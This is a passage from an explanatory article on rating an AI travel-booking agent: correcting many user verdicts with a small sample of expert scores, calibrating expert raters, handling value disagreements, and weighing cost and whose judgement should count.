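| Was the fare reasonable for a last-minute flight? | Two specialists | Grade |
| Did the new flight fit the traveller's plans? | The traveller | Yes, no or cannot tell |
| Was the agent pleasant to deal with? | The traveller | Grade |
| Did the refund arrive? | The traveller, some weeks later | Yes or no |
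| May the agent spend $200 extra without asking? | The developer, who sets a rule that users can change | No rating |

The last question doesn't belong in a rating form, because if raters answered it for each run, the agent would learn a mixture of their spending habits.

### Correcting user scores with a few expert scores

A developer often has thousands of user verdicts but can afford only a few hundred from experts. Suppose users approve 82% of 10,000 runs, and experts score a random sample of 200 of them. The table shows the verdicts on those 200 runs.

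| | Expert approves | Expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves | 58% | 22% | 80% |
| User rejects | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| Total | 62% | 38% | 100% |

She wants to know what share of all 10,000 runs experts would approve. The obvious correction is to subtract the 18-point difference between users and experts from 82%, which gives 64%.

She calculates the standard error from how much the difference between the expert's verdict and the user's varies from run to run. The expert's verdict minus the user's is −1 in 22% of runs, +1 in 4% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.26 − 0.18² = 0.228. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives 3.4 percentage points. The variance of the expert verdicts alone is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236, which also gives 3.4 points, so adding the 10,000 user verdicts barely reduces the standard error.

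They help more if she gives them less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general formula with a weight λ, which for this example becomes

estimate = 62% + λ (82% − 80%)

Here 62% is the experts' approval rate on the 200 runs, and the bracketed term compares the users' approval of all runs with their approval of the 200. Users liked the 200 runs slightly less than the rest, so these runs were probably a little worse than average, and 62% is probably a little too low as an estimate of the experts' approval rate on all runs.

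The weight determines how much to raise the estimate. Experts approve 72.5% of the runs that users approve (58 of 80) and 20% of those that users reject (4 of 20). Experts are therefore 52.5 percentage points more likely to approve a run if the user approved it, so the best weight is about 0.5. The estimate becomes 63%, with a standard error of 3.1 points.

The formula is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, even if users are far too lenient. The idea is an old one from survey sampling, as *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) recounts, and machine-learning researchers now call it prediction-powered inference. Scores from an LLM judge can also take the place of the user ratings.

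### Why the gain depends on correlation

User verdicts can remove only the part of the experts' variation that they predict. With the best weight and a very large number of user verdicts, the remaining variance is

(expert variance / number of expert scores) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between user and expert verdicts. In the example ρ is 0.43, so users predict only 19% of the variance. The next table shows what the same 200 expert scores would be worth at other correlations.

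| Correlation | Standard error in points | Equivalent number of expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 208 |
| 0.43 | 3.1 | 246 |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 313 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 556 |

Users' leniency doesn't matter when combining their ratings with experts' ratings, because users who approved every run that experts approved, and some others, would still be useful. But when the two groups' approval rates differ, binary verdicts limit the correlation between their ratings. If users approve 80% of runs and experts approve 62%, the correlation can't exceed 0.64, even if users approve every run that experts approve.

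Graded user ratings can predict expert verdicts better than yes-or-no ratings. Suppose users choose among five stars, and the 80% of runs they approve are made up of the 50% of all runs that get five stars and the 30% that get four. If experts approve 86% of the five-star runs, 50% of the four-star runs and 20% of the rest, the totals are the same as before, but the stars predict 29% of the variance in expert verdicts. The 200 expert scores are then worth 282, compared with 246 when users give only a yes or no. If experts approved four-star and five-star runs equally often, the extra level would add nothing.

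The correction can also make an estimate worse when there are very few expert scores, because the developer has to estimate λ from them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data and n expert scores, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2) for the correction to help. This minimum is 0.07 for 200 scores and 0.35 for ten. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) also finds that the weighted correction can do worse than expert scores alone when these are scarce, and proposes more stable versions.

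The standard error of 3.1 points also doesn't account for which experts the developer hired. If specialists' approval rates typically differ from the profession's average by 8 points, and three specialists share the 200 runs, differences in their strictness add an uncertainty of 8/√3 = 4.6 points, bringing the total to about 5.6 points. Scoring more runs with the same three people would barely reduce this total, so the developer would do better to divide the work among more specialists.

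### Calibrating experts

Calibration means getting raters to apply a scale in the same way. The evidence from psychiatrists and physicians suggests a procedure for agent runs.

1. Give every expert the same record of the run, including the user's request, any wishes she stated and the final state of the bookings. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 35.3% of cases without enough context and in 25.8% of those with it.
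2. Have each expert score about 30 runs alone, then calculate agreement separately for each question. An overall figure could hide a question like the psychiatrists' "boundaries".
3. Discuss the questions with poor agreement, and ask what each expert was looking for. If it turns out to be a fact, make it a separate yes-or-no question.
4. Test the new instructions on different runs, which the experts again score alone. Agreement on runs they have already discussed may only show that they remember the discussion.
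5. Repeat some runs weeks later to find out how often each expert contradicts herself.

Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions can lead experts to go along with a view that some of them don't hold. Having experts score new runs alone reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since they may still follow a rule that a senior colleague argued for. The developer can reduce it further by keeping the discussion to what the words in the instructions mean, rather than which expert's score was right.

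Close supervision has other drawbacks. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year. They wrote test conversations with a chatbot that looks up documents, and corrected its answers. The group in direct contact with the researchers produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones, than the group that communicated through an outside company. The first group earned an hourly wage while the second had an incentive per task, which may explain part of the difference.

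When a question has a right answer, another expert can settle disagreements between expert raters. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently judged whether individual responses met each criterion. The researchers then compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. This let the researchers set a realistic standard for their automatic grader, which only had to do about as well as a physician.

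### When to leave a disagreement unresolved

A fourth expert can't settle a dispute over values. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that "there's no blood test for a good response". If experts still disagree after seeing the same evidence and agreeing on the facts, the fourth expert's tie-breaking vote would only record which side they take.

The developer can then record each score with the approach behind it. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their approach before they start rating, so that "unacceptable to those who require a disclaimer" remains distinct from "unacceptable to everyone". They also suggest involving a person or making the system more cautious when disagreement is strong. For example, an agent could ask before acting when specialists are split on whether a $200 surcharge is worth paying.

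But the agent will sometimes have to act without asking, and whatever it does will favour one side of the disagreement. For example, a chatbot has to either include a disclaimer or leave it out. The developer still has to decide which side to favour, but keeping the disagreement in the data lets her do so openly and change the decision later without collecting new ratings. If she knows where people will use the system, she can favour experts whose approach suits that setting, such as those who put safety first for a crisis line.

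### The objection from cost

Expert ratings are expensive. In GDPval, each comparison took experts over an hour, and OpenAI first required them to complete a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. At that pace, 200 scores take more than 200 hours. The user verdicts in the correction example were equivalent to about 46 additional expert scores, which would save about 46 hours of expert work but leave most of the cost.

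An automatic grader is much cheaper than an expert. OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, perhaps because the grader was itself an OpenAI model. *MKA* reports 96.2% agreement for its grader on factual criteria. A developer can therefore automate factual checks first and reserve experts for questions that need judgement. Experts need to rate only a random sample of those to correct the cheaper scores.

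The number of expert scores a developer needs depends on the decision. If she will release the agent only with at least 80% expert approval, an estimate of 63% with a standard error of 3 to 6 points is enough to decide against release. To distinguish 63% from 65%, she would need thousands of scores, and the extra precision may not be worth the money.

### Whether experts should overrule users

A less obvious drawback of the correction is that it estimates what experts would approve and uses users' verdicts only as evidence of that. If a traveller rejects a run because the new airport is two hours from her home, but a specialist approves it, the corrected figure counts the run as a success.

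The developer can check how much this matters by reviewing the runs on which users and experts disagreed. In the example, only users approved 44 of the 200 runs, and only experts approved 8. Suppose the expert objected in 14 of the 44 only to a price the traveller was happy to pay, and the flight didn't suit the traveller in 5 of the 8. If the traveller's view decides these 19 runs, 14 become successes and 5 become failures, so the total number of successes rises from 124 to 133, or from 62% to 66.5%. The other 30 runs that only users approved remain failures, because those users didn't know something was missing.

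Experts also don't represent everyone with relevant knowledge. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers and peer support workers may judge a mental health chatbot differently from psychiatrists. A strict rule about disclaimers may discourage people who have no other support from using the chatbot, while a lax one may keep someone in a crisis from getting professional help. Psychiatrists can estimate these risks, but the choice between them also affects people outside the panel.

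The user's authority also has limits. A traveller can decide to pay more for an earlier flight because the money is hers. But if she gives the agent five stars for claiming a refund on a flight she took, that rating shouldn't count in the agent's favour, because the refund is at someone else's expense.
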